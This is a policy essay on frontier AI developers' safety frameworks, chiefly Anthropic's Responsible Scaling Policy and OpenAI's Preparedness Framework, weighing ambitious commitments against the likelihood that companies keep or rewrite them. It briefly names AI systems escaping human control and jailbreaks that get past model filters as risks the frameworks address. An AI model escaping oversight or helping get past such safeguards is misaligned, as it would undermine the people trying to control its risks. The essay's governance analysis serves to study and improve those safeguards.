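# Ambitious AI safety commitments and the likelihood that developers keep them

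## What safety frameworks promise and how they are graded

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for keeping catastrophic risk from its most capable models at an acceptable level. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and a smaller company, Magic, in July 2024. Another 13 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write frameworks by February 2025. The risks these frameworks address include biological and chemical weapons made with a model's help, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set the threshold for a catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, and acknowledge that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. At the time, developers had no common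 standard for how much of this risk is acceptable, so each decided for itself.

Most safety frameworks describe how the developer's models could contribute to a catastrophe, how the developer will test for the abilities that would make this possible, which safeguards it will put in place, and who in the company is responsible for making sure all this happens. Much of a framework concerns models the developer has not built yet, so an outsider assessing it has to judge both how much safety its promises would bring if kept and how likely the developer is to keep them. The promises that would remove the most risk tend to be expensive, which can make the developer less likely to keep them.

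### If-then commitments

The central promises in a framework are what Anthropic called "conditional, or if-then, commitments" in the post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The "if" is a level of dangerous ability in a model, called a capability threshold. A model reaches one threshold in Anthropic's current framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use biological or chemical weapons.

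The "then" is a set of safeguards. For a model like that, a developer might promise to block requests for help with weapons and to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters, which is why security takes up so much of these documents.

The developer then tests its new models for signs that they have reached the threshold. If a model falls well short, nothing changes. If it has reached the threshold, or the developer cannot rule that out, the safeguards must be in place before work continues. A strict framework also contains a pause commitment, under which the developer stops training the model or withholds its release until the safeguards are ready. Alaga and colleagues call the point at which this happens a "red line".

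A conditional promise like this requires little of a developer until the condition is met. By then the developer has a valuable model, the safeguards may have turned out harder to build than expected, and competitors may be close behind. A company that made the promise in good faith may then regret making it.

### Safety levels, thresholds and attackers

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The original version matched levels of capability with sets of required safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recounts that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy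 potentially catastrophic models without sufficient safeguards.

ASL-3 is the level that matters most in practice. It includes classifiers (separate AI models that screen what users type and what the main model answers), controls on who may use the model without those classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security measures. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic keeps the ASL labels only for protections that already exist. It found a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid", and now describes the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make. It also separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone.

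OpenAI's counterpart, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's capacity to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a route with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering process without a human.

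The two thresholds trigger different duties. For a High model, OpenAI promises strong safeguards before release and security controls during development. For a Critical model, it promises safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI had not worked out the Critical safeguards when it wrote the 2025 text, so it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified them. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed at that level.

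A third vocabulary comes from RAND, an American research organisation, which in 2024 published a scale of five security levels for protecting model weights. RAND ranks the levels by the attackers a developer could probably keep out: SL1 for amateurs, SL2 for professionals looking for easy targets, SL3 for criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 for the routine operations of the most capable state agencies, and SL5 for those agencies when the theft is a top priority for them. Anthropic uses the scale in its recommendations to the industry. It suggests security roughly at SL4 once a model can replace the rare specialists someone would need to develop novel biological or chemical weapons.

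ASLs are sets of safeguards, High and Critical describe what a model can do, and the RAND levels describe which attackers a developer can keep out. They are easy to confuse because all three are ordered scales. A complete if-then commitment on theft needs something from each: a capability that triggers it, an attacker to defend against, and the safeguards to put in place.

### The 2024 grading rubric

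Alaga and colleagues wanted to help governments, researchers and civil society groups compare frameworks, and hoped that public grades would push companies to improve them. Their rubric has seven criteria, grouped into three categories. Each criterion is supported by more concrete questions, called indicators, that help graders decide on a mark. There are 21 indicators in total.

| Category | Criterion | What the grader judges | Indicators |
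|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether the framework, if adhered to, would probably keep risk acceptable | 3 |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail | 4 |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet | 3 |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely the company is to comply | 4 |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether the staff responsible have the means and independence to do the job | 2 |
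| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them | 3 |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether third parties examine the framework and how the company carries it out | 2 |

To judge credibility, for instance, a grader looks for a clear causal path from the promised measures to lower risk, empirical evidence for that path, and agreement among experts. Each criterion gets a letter from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). A B means the framework mostly satisfies the criterion and needs only minor improvements; a D means it partially satisfies the criterion and has major gaps. The grade also reflects whether the developer's effort matches the stakes. Graders could use surveys, rounds of anonymous scoring and discussion, or audits with access to confidential information. The paper describes audits as especially useful for judging credibility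 and all three adherence criteria, which makes sense because much of the relevant evidence is held inside the company.

They acknowledge that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that the middle grades are hard to tell apart, and that the seven criteria are unweighted although they are unlikely to matter equally. A later scheme, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), replaces letters with percentages, giving 0% for a criterion that the developer never mentions and 50% for one that it addresses moderately. This allows finer distinctions near the bottom of the scale, but it does not settle what to do when the same feature of a promise deserves a high mark on one criterion and a low mark on another.

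### One promise, two grades

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) defines effectiveness as the degree to which a framework would keep risks acceptable "if adhered to". Graders therefore assume that the developer does everything it has written down, and consider doubts about whether it will do so under adherence. This separation is sensible, since a grader who mixed the two could not tell a weak promise from a strong one that nobody believes. However, ambition can count in a framework's favor under effectiveness and against it under feasibility, where graders consider whether the proposed measures are realistic or "overly ambitious" given what the developer can currently do.

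Take two invented developers, Alder and Birch. Both expect to build a model that could help a small team make a biological weapon, and both promise to pause if their safeguards are not ready by then. Alder promises to protect the model's weights against theft by states, including the best intelligence services. Birch promises to protect them against criminal groups. In RAND's terms Alder is aiming at SL5 and Birch at SL3. A grader might mark them like this:

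| Criterion | Alder (theft by states) | Birch (theft by criminal groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | B | D |
| Feasibility | E | B |
| Compliance | D | B |

Birch gets a D for credibility because a hostile government could still steal its model even if Birch kept every promise. Alder promises security that would close that gap, but nobody may yet know how to deliver it. Anthropic treats security against the world's best-resourced attackers as a matter for "moonshot" research projects. Alder's measures would probably also slow its own researchers every day, giving them reasons to look for shortcuts, so its compliance grade drops as well.

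The letter grades alone do not show which framework is better. A reader who counts them equally will prefer Birch, and the rubric's layout encourages this preference, since three of the seven criteria concern adherence and only two concern effectiveness. Alaga and colleagues expected people to average the grades in their heads. They advise against a single overall grade, though a footnote sketches a formula that would multiply the three categories together.

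Even if Alder cannot build its safeguards, it can always pause, because pausing requires no new science. So if the pause commitment is firm, Alder can still keep its overall promise when a safeguard proves impossible, though doing so would be very costly. The doubt then shifts from feasibility to compliance, and in particular to whether Alder's leaders would really withhold a finished model, perhaps for years, while Birch sells a similar one. The rubric gives limited help with this question. It defines compliance by its likelihood, but its indicators deal mostly with whether staff carry out the policy, and much less with whether leaders will still want the policy once it starts to harm the company.

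### Relaxation and breach

A developer that does not want to keep a commitment can either breach it or relax it. In a breach, the developer leaves the text unchanged but does not do what it requires. In a relaxation, the developer changes the text to require less, either before the commitment falls due or just as it does.

An October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) records both a breach and a relaxation of the same commitment. The first RSP, from 2023, required the company to evaluate its models every three months. Anthropic reported that it had finished the most recent round three days late, a small breach that it judged to pose minimal risk. The new version of the policy then lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. A round of tests that took five months would have broken the 2023 commitment but complied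 with the 2024 one.

Relaxing a commitment does not always reduce safety. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological threat in question involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick that gets past the filters) than from theft. If that is right, the dropped requirement was removing little risk and was less stringent than it looked. Outsiders who doubt the argument still cannot call the change a violation.

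The frameworks are voluntary. A company needs the other party's agreement to change a contract and must persuade a legislature to change a law, but a developer writes its own safety framework, is the only party bound by it, and can amend it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn of a change until that day. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models became Critical, so readers had notice that its strictest provisions might change. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on such frameworks, but Anthropic deals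 with legal requirements that exceed or differ from the RSP in separate documents and still calls the RSP voluntary.

There is good reason to let developers revise their frameworks, since the science is young and Alaga and colleagues expect the first version of any framework to be inadequate. They count revision as one of the four indicators of robustness. But none of their 21 indicators covers how hard it is for a developer to weaken its own text. This matters when grading the likelihood of fulfilment, which is the probability that a developer meets a commitment as first written when it falls due. A developer could have no breaches on its record and still have a likelihood close to zero. If Alder replaces "states" with "criminal groups" a month before its model reaches the threshold, it breaks no rule, and a grader using the new text will have to raise Alder's marks for feasibility and compliance.

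## The view that commitments should match what safety requires

The most demanding answer to the problem of Alder and Birch is that a developer should work out which safeguards would make the risk from its models acceptable, and then promise exactly those, however burdensome they are. If nobody knows how to build the safeguards yet, the developer should wait. Versions of this view come from researchers who expect advanced AI to end in disaster, professional writers of safety standards, and many of those who objected when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. They broadly agree on how a developer should set its standard but disagree about how much its promise to meet that standard is worth.

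### Working back from acceptable risk

Engineers in hazardous industries usually choose safeguards to meet a limit, set in advance, on how often an accident of a given size may happen. They estimate how often it would happen and add protection until the estimate falls below the limit. American regulators, for example, expect the designers of a nuclear reactor to show that its core would be damaged no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. An operator who finds the cooling system expensive can look for a cheaper one but cannot change the limit.

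Birch could do the same calculation. The numbers here are invented, but the method is real. Suppose Birch will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. It thinks a hostile government has a 10% chance of stealing its model in any given year, and that a theft would have a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe. Together these give a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. Birch therefore has to cut the chance of theft to 1%, and further still if its model could do harm in other ways, since every route to catastrophe counts toward the same limit. The calculation doesn't consider what the extra security would cost. Security against criminal groups won't reduce the risk enough, so Birch must promise more or stop.

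No developer had published a calculation like this when *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The paper appeared in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose authors speak only for themselves. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long been pessimistic about advanced AI. The five companies listed dangerous capabilities and promised to watch for them, but none stated how much risk it would accept once its safeguards were in place or described a process for estimating that risk.

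Collman and colleagues compare managing AI risk to crossing a minefield. You need to avoid the mines you can detect, get better at detecting them, and have some way of not stepping on the ones you can't detect. They found that most frameworks attempted the first and largely ignored the last. Anthropic, for instance, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the danger was not yet well understood. Collman and colleagues object that a lack of understanding is a reason to assume more risk, and that a developer could justify the omission by showing that the risk from persuasion is below some stated percentage.

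They also suspect the numbers are missing because an honest total would look reckless enough to frighten investors and legislators, which gives companies a strong incentive not to calculate one. They don't expect engineers at these companies to find adequate safeguards against a misaligned superintelligence, so using their own estimates in the method leads to a halt. A developer that thinks catastrophe is very unlikely could do the same calculation and continue. Collman and colleagues would also let the developer count the benefits of its research, provided it published its estimates and reasons.

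This view is hard to apply because nobody knows what numbers to use. In 2023, when ASL-3 models were still hypothetical, some forecasters and safety researchers informally put the chance that such a model would cause human extinction as high as 5% a year. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Nine months later, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, reported in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could not make a good case that the relevant risk was low without those protections. It also still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite paying for a large randomised trial. If the evidence is that unclear, developers cannot measure risk nearly precisely enough to apply a limit of 1 in 10,000.

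Collman and colleagues reply that a developer should publish its guess anyway and revise it as it learns. They expect outsiders to say the number is wrong, and regard that criticism as the point of publishing it. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. This is a good argument for openness, but it is less reassuring about the result, because a company that sets its own limit and makes its own estimates can adjust either until it is allowed to proceed.

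### A standard that practice can fail

Suppose Birch ignores all this, delivers the security it promised, and hires an auditor who confirms it. Birch now has a perfect record, and its framework would not count it as a failure if a foreign government copied its model. A developer that bases its standard on what it already does, or soon will do, can no longer use that standard to identify shortcomings in its practices.

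When a commitment is based on what safety requires, people can see how far a developer falls short of it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, hoped that once a developer had written down what it thinks is safe, other people would have something definite to argue with. Greenblatt said this in *What's up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* (2023), a dialogue with Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong. Greenblatt also thought that a written policy would make it easier for employees to object or blow the whistle.

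Anthropic's old policy eventually exposed a gap of this kind. People generally took its higher levels to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky wrote that he saw no plausible way to achieve this in the time the company expected to have, unless it paused, potentially for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect was much the same. This is useful for the public to know, and a framework limited to achievable measures might never have revealed it.

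The shortfall came out late, though. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Habryka says he had been telling Anthropic employees for years that the security promises were unachievable, and that they mostly dismissed him. He thinks the promises also misled people about strategy. When he warned that China would steal the weights of any powerful American model, he was told this couldn't happen because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. People had taken the promise as evidence that Anthropic could prevent the theft. So a demanding standard shows the shortfall only if the developer is also candid about where it stands today.

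A company could publish a list of the safeguards that would make risk acceptable without promising to adopt them, and add that it does not expect to have them in time. Anthropic now does something close to this in its recommendations to the industry. In the 2023 dialogue, Habryka distinguished a document that predicts what a company will do from one that binds it. He argued that if companies treat the document as binding, they will avoid committing to anything real and leave the most important decisions as an "IOU" to fill in later.

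The same argument applies to the hope that frameworks will serve as templates for legislation. The evaluation nonprofit METR introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), describing them as a first step and predicting that voluntary commitments would not be enough. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed, but expected the policies to make regulation easier by giving governments information about existing practice and something to improve on. Legislators who start from a statement of what safety requires can decide to ask for less, but if they start from a list of what companies already do, they have to work out what is missing, usually with less technical help than the companies have.

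Several laws now build on company frameworks, but Karnofsky says that none has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about what is feasible without slowing the industry, and find it much easier to require what developers already do. A reader of his post objected that the EU's code of practice allows a company to go ahead only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. That is the acceptable-risk rule almost word for word, but the company makes the determination using its own framework, so it decides how strict the rule is.

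### Binding the company early

The argument for an actual promise is that the developer should decide what to do before it has a valuable model at stake. By the time the promise falls due, the evidence of danger will probably be ambiguous, and people with something to lose tend to read ambiguous evidence the convenient way. Ulysses similarly had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. According to Habryka, Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to a mast.

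A company that seriously meant to keep a commitment to pause would prepare for it in advance. Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues found no other promise like this in the frameworks they reviewed, and they were troubled that Anthropic later removed it. Without such preparation, a company reaches the threshold for pausing while it needs the revenue from the dangerous model.

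If crossing a threshold forces a company to stop, its staff come under pressure to find that the model has not crossed it, a side effect that supporters of binding the decision tend to underrate. Karnofsky says that under the old policy Anthropic would have had to keep arguing either that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards were sufficient, because the alternative was so damaging. Wishful thinking then affects the measurement instead of the decision, and outsiders may find it harder to spot there. This is a strong objection to letting a company test its own models against its own red lines, but a weaker one if somebody else does the testing.

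### The LeCun test

A safety commitment made early has to hold through changes in a developer's mood, management and possibly beliefs. In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman (2024), who leads a safety research group at Anthropic but was giving his own views, proposed a test of whether a policy is written well enough to do that. The test is to imagine that another frontier developer adopts the policy as binding and puts someone in charge of carrying it out who thinks the worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, one should still expect that developer to behave safely, or at least to fail in a way that everyone can see. Bowman called this the LeCun test, evidently after Yann LeCun, a prominent computer scientist who dismisses such worries.

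Bowman took cybersecurity standards as his model. A firm that thinks no hacker will ever target it probably still gets some real protection from following a common standard such as SOC 2.

A policy specific enough to bind even sceptical managers would make it easier to estimate whether a developer will keep its word, because the estimate would no longer depend on guessing what the developer's leaders really believe. Suppose a developer called Birch promises "appropriate security against criminal groups". A sceptical manager can satisfy that with a memo. The same manager would have much less room to evade a promise that no single employee can copy the model weights, and that an outside firm will try to steal them twice a year and publish the result.

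But the second version works only if Birch has picked the right measures. In the same essay, Bowman warned that a policy with too much detail too early can commit a company to "needless costly busywork", while one that is too vague earns little trust. The LeCun test favours detail, which is risky when the science is young. *The current state of RSPs* concludes that nobody knows how to write a policy that passes the test without making it extremely conservative. When Anthropic replaced its original list of ASL-3 security measures with a description of the attackers it had to keep out, at least one critic complained that the new text was far too vague to pass. The critic then came to support the change, persuaded that nobody could yet say which measures should be fixed in advance, but still wanted outside auditors, who can judge whether a company has met a general standard without needing a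 list.

Karnofsky thinks it was never sensible to design policies that would improve a company where nobody cares about safety, because nobody understands the risks well enough to write the instructions. He argues that the attempt produces rigid rules. Safety staff then spend time on compliance instead of more important work, colleagues who think a rule unreasonable satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose, and people eventually come to resent safety work in general. His example is Anthropic's effort to limit how fast data can leave its network, which would slow down anyone stealing model weights. He considers it a reasonable bet, but worries that this and the wider focus on weights drew attention away from the many small, dull improvements that make a company generally more secure. He thinks policies help mostly through employees who believe in them.

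Karnofsky has seen the policy operate from the inside, which few of his critics have, and the worry about misdirected effort is believable. But the conclusion is uncomfortable, because if a framework works only where people already believe in it, its text gives outsiders little evidence about companies whose beliefs are in doubt, and those are the companies they most need evidence about. Outside pressure could lead such a company to hire believers, as Karnofsky suggests, but then the pressure has to respond to what the company does, and the wording of its policy hardly matters.

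Bowman's thought experiment also assumes that the policy is binding on the sceptic. In practice, a sceptic in charge of a framework could propose amending it.

### A promise the company can rewrite

The main objection to this view is that a developer that can change its policy whenever it likes seems not to be bound by it, and stricter wording only makes the policy sound more impressive.

Habryka pressed the point against Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier defended the RSP as clear about when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the text had been clear, and that whether Anthropic might later change it was a separate matter. "That's not how commitments work," Habryka answered. He imagined a LessWrong user who worries that the site will share private messages. The site's operators point to the privacy policy, which says they will never do so. A week later, they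 use a clause that lets them change the policy, and send the messages to strangers. The user would not be impressed to hear that the original answer had accurately described the policy at the time.

Taken literally, the objection goes too far, because rewriting a public promise is a burden too. Karnofsky started pushing for the new version in February 2025 and needed a year to get it, and he says that "we can revise anytime" is not remotely how it felt. Roughly, a company that looks only to its own interest will keep a promise as long as keeping it is less of a burden than rewriting it, which can lose trust, upset staff and take up management time. A revisable promise therefore does bind, up to a point. This view still has a problem, because safeguards chosen without regard to the burden on the company will often be very burdensome, and the promises that would remove the most risk are then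 the most likely to be rewritten.

Some who want demanding standards accept this and stop giving much credit for voluntary promises. Before the 2026 revision, a reviewer of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had already called the policy's presentation misleading, because the text did not strictly require a pause and the reviewer did not expect one. After the revision, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that only statements of intent were left, and that Anthropic's employees should stop saying "committed" when they mean "intending". In his view, outsiders can either trust the company's leaders to choose well or not, and the document does little to help them decide. A grader who agreed would still score a framework on whether its safeguards are sufficient, but would treat the promise to adopt them as weak evidence of what the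 company will do.

The other response is to raise R. In 2023 Greenblatt already regarded it as mostly a benefit that a published policy makes it harder for a developer to become less safe. A notice period would make it harder still. Alder might promise that it can tighten its framework at once, but that any weakening takes effect only six months after publication. It could then no longer replace "states" with "criminal groups" a month before its model reaches the threshold. Mowshowitz similarly gives Anthropic credit for announcing its change before it had to, and thinks that quietly rewriting the policy just before a release would have been much worse.

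A notice period would prevent sudden changes to a commitment, but it would not stop a company that plans ahead. Anthropic revised its policy while its leaders still thought the most demanding thresholds might be up to two years away, so it could have given six months' notice and made the same change. The delay would have given critics time to organise, which matters if, as Mowshowitz argues, public anger was always the enforcement mechanism. To bind itself more firmly, a company would have to give somebody else a veto, and the strength of that veto would depend on the rules behind it. Habryka complained in 2023 that a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that Anthropic had not said how large.

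Karnofsky also wants some resistance to revising commitments, though less than he encountered. He wants people to examine each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. People who want commitments to bind a company against its later judgment will find this hard to accept, because they expect that judgment to be unreliable. But few of them want commitments to be unbreakable. Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody, including people who think Anthropic should pause, wants it to keep a commitment purely because it made one, if the resulting pause would make no sense. They want the company to have to prove its case for loosening a commitment to someone who does not profit from the answer, before it makes the change.

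## The view that developers should promise only what they can deliver

Holden Karnofsky thinks Anthropic should never have made its old promises in the form it did, and he doesn't think it should have made them harder to loosen. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that a developer should commit to safeguards it can realistically put in place while it keeps building models, and should separately set out what it would take to make AI safe across the whole industry. On this view, Birch's promise to keep out criminal groups may well be better than Alder's promise to keep out states, as long as the promise is hard for Birch to keep.

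Karnofsky was defending his own employer and a revision he had led, and a commenter on his post pointed out that his family stands to gain a great deal from the company's success. But he was also criticising his own earlier work, since he helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He says he accepted safeguards that looked unachievable because he expected companies to object to any that were impossible, and thought some might become possible in time. He didn't expect people to treat the result as hard promises that would be very difficult to revise.

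### The most safety for the cost

Karnofsky wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake. He worries that a safeguard that burdens the business heavily and removes little risk will use up staff time and goodwill that other safety work needs.

Suppose Alder's model has a 10 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and Alder is considering three safeguards. The numbers are invented.

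| Safeguard | Cost | Yearly risk removed (in 10,000) | Risk removed per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against requests for help with weapons | $10 million | 4 | 4 |
| Security against criminal groups | $50 million | 2 | 0.4 |
| Security against states | $2 billion | 3 | 0.015 |

Under Karnofsky's rule, Alder should start with the filters, then add security against criminals, and think hard before paying for the last item, which is more than 250 times worse value than the first. The rule ranks the safeguards but doesn't determine how many to buy. If Alder buys the first two, it still has a yearly risk of 4 in 10,000. To decide whether that is good enough, it needs a limit on risk or a budget as well as the ratio.

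Karnofsky accepts that voluntary policies won't make the risk very low. He hopes they will lower it somewhat, but acknowledges that this depends on how one sees the problem. Some people think disaster is close to certain unless developers do dramatically better than anyone is on track to do, which would make small improvements almost worthless. Karnofsky thinks small improvements add up. Much of his disagreement with more pessimistic researchers comes from this difference, which arguments about the wording of commitments can't resolve.

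### What makes a good target

A rigid promise makes it harder for a developer to do the wrong thing later, unless the developer failed to foresee what the right thing would be, in which case the promise makes that harder instead. Karnofsky concludes that a developer should bind itself tightly only where it is confident that the promise will still look good when it falls due, and he now thinks such confidence is rarer than he once believed.

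He wants developers to choose targets that are ambitious, achievable and "robustly beneficial". His examples come from the third safety level, ASL-3. Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks were ambitious and proved achievable. Its security standard was harder to classify because people at the company read it in two ways. Some thought it required protection against sophisticated employees with authorized access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it excluded those employees, in which case Anthropic probably met the standard without some of the special controls it was building, and the target wasn't very ambitious.

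A target is robustly beneficial if it still looks like a good use of effort after circumstances change. Karnofsky isn't sure that even the successful targets meet this standard. He thinks very strong resistance to jailbreaks on a few topics may be worth less than moderate resistance on many, and he has similar doubts about the focus on model weights.

He expects people to put more effort into a realistic target than an impossible one, just as he runs five kilometres faster when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher levels so that they were easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Instead, it put its own plans into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, most of them with dates, that it does not treat as hard commitments.

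### Preparing for the fourth level

Karnofsky's main evidence against unachievable targets is what he saw when Anthropic began preparing for ASL-4. The company had never defined this level in detail, but people generally took it to require security against state-backed attackers once models could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research.

Work towards the third level had been urgent and focused. For the fourth, he says, staff could either try "Hail Marys", long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or keep improving security gradually and hope the requirement didn't apply soon. If he is right, the stricter promise led to less urgency than the easier one.

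Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing it could mean a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, though.

Such pressure can change a finding even if nobody lies. Suppose Alder's testers think there is an even chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it means switching on another filter, they will probably do so to be safe. If crossing it means a year without new models, their colleagues will want them to be nearly certain and will suggest more tests in the meantime. The company thus reaches different findings from the same evidence.

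Anthropic's behaviour fits this pattern. In May 2025 it turned on its ASL-3 protections without being sure that it needed them, and it describes their cost as reasonable. In February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like", and pressure can influence a decision most when the evidence is subjective.

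A LessWrong commenter, aysja, accepted this account but drew the opposite lesson. Aysja argued that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to misjudge its own models, that is reason to doubt the company can govern itself, and removing the pause leaves it free to release very unsafe models. Karnofsky replied in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he meant psychological pressure, such as people's reluctance to admit a mistake, rather than pressure from executives, and that he didn't think it showed a failure of governance. His reply only partly answers the objection, because his case for the revision depends on the pressure being strong enough to distort a risk assessment, whatever its source.

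If he is right about the cause, Anthropic should have become more willing to report bad news once that no longer led to a pause. There is some sign of this. The new policy requires regular Risk Reports on the danger from all the company's models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic used its August 2026 report to correct its February report. The company had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, and it raised its rating of the earlier risk from "very low" to "low".

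A stronger case came in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing for Anthropic's share offering in which the company says it has met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The old policy used a similar test for its highest research threshold, one of those Karnofsky had said would be so damaging to declare. Under the new policy, the main consequence of meeting the threshold is that Anthropic should pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap.

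The timing fits Karnofsky's theory, but other things may explain the announcement. A company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose what it knows, and Anthropic was also under outside scrutiny. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic was slow to declare it even though no pause was at stake. The company also based its November finding on the models it expects to build. It said its newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", so under the old policy it might still have argued that no pause was due.

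### The grey zone

When Karnofsky helped to design these policies, he imagined a single threshold. A model would become dangerous, tests would show it, and the developer would stop and use the results to persuade governments to act. He now thinks there are two thresholds, far apart. A developer reaches the first when it can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, and the second when it can convince people who don't already agree that the risk is high. He calls the space between them the "grey zone", and expects Anthropic to be in it for a long time.

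Biology is the clearest example. Anthropic says its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, but passing them doesn't show that a novice could make a biological weapon. Laboratory trials might show this, but they take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in.

This matters for a pause commitment because the old policy put the pause at the first line, where a developer has no evidence to show others that would justify stopping. Karnofsky expects that a developer that paused there would look "deluded and over-alarmist" in the current political climate, while its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He makes the same complaint about escape clauses, which let a developer lower its safeguards if rivals lack them. He thinks hardly anyone would notice if a developer invoked one, though people had hoped that doing so would alarm the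 public.

According to aysja, the grey zone makes things worse for Anthropic. If nobody can measure the risk, no developer knows whether it is acting safely, and aysja argued that Anthropic had responded to the difficulty of drawing red lines by removing them. Karnofsky agreed that the political outlook had deteriorated but thought the technical picture had improved. He denied that a looser policy is more reckless, because he doesn't accept that pausing is clearly the best way to reduce risk.

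The grey zone, where the evidence is unclear, is a good reason to doubt that a pause by one company would persuade governments, but not a reason to think the models are safe. The old policy put the burden of proof in such cases on the company that wanted to continue. Karnofsky's argument shifts much of that burden to whoever wants the company to stop.

### Three options for Anthropic

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing in a personal capacity on GovAI's blog, began with a rather negative view of the revision but came to view it more favorably as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could honor the pause commitment, which would mean falling behind and, in the company's view, losing its ability to do safety research. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to overall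 risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer something else in return.

They preferred the last option because they thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to leave promises in place that nobody would keep. They already thought a real pause was unlikely, so they saw less to lose than other critics. Even Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon its old promises, although he wanted people to hold it accountable for having made them.

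The third option doesn't remove the temptation Williams and Freund saw in the second. Anthropic can still decide to go ahead partly because its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, though its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the Risk Report. Anthropic could also have published the new goals while leaving the old commitment in place until it fell due. Karnofsky says this would not obviously have been wrong. He rejected it because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, and because he thought dropping the commitment at the last possible moment would send other companies a worse signal.

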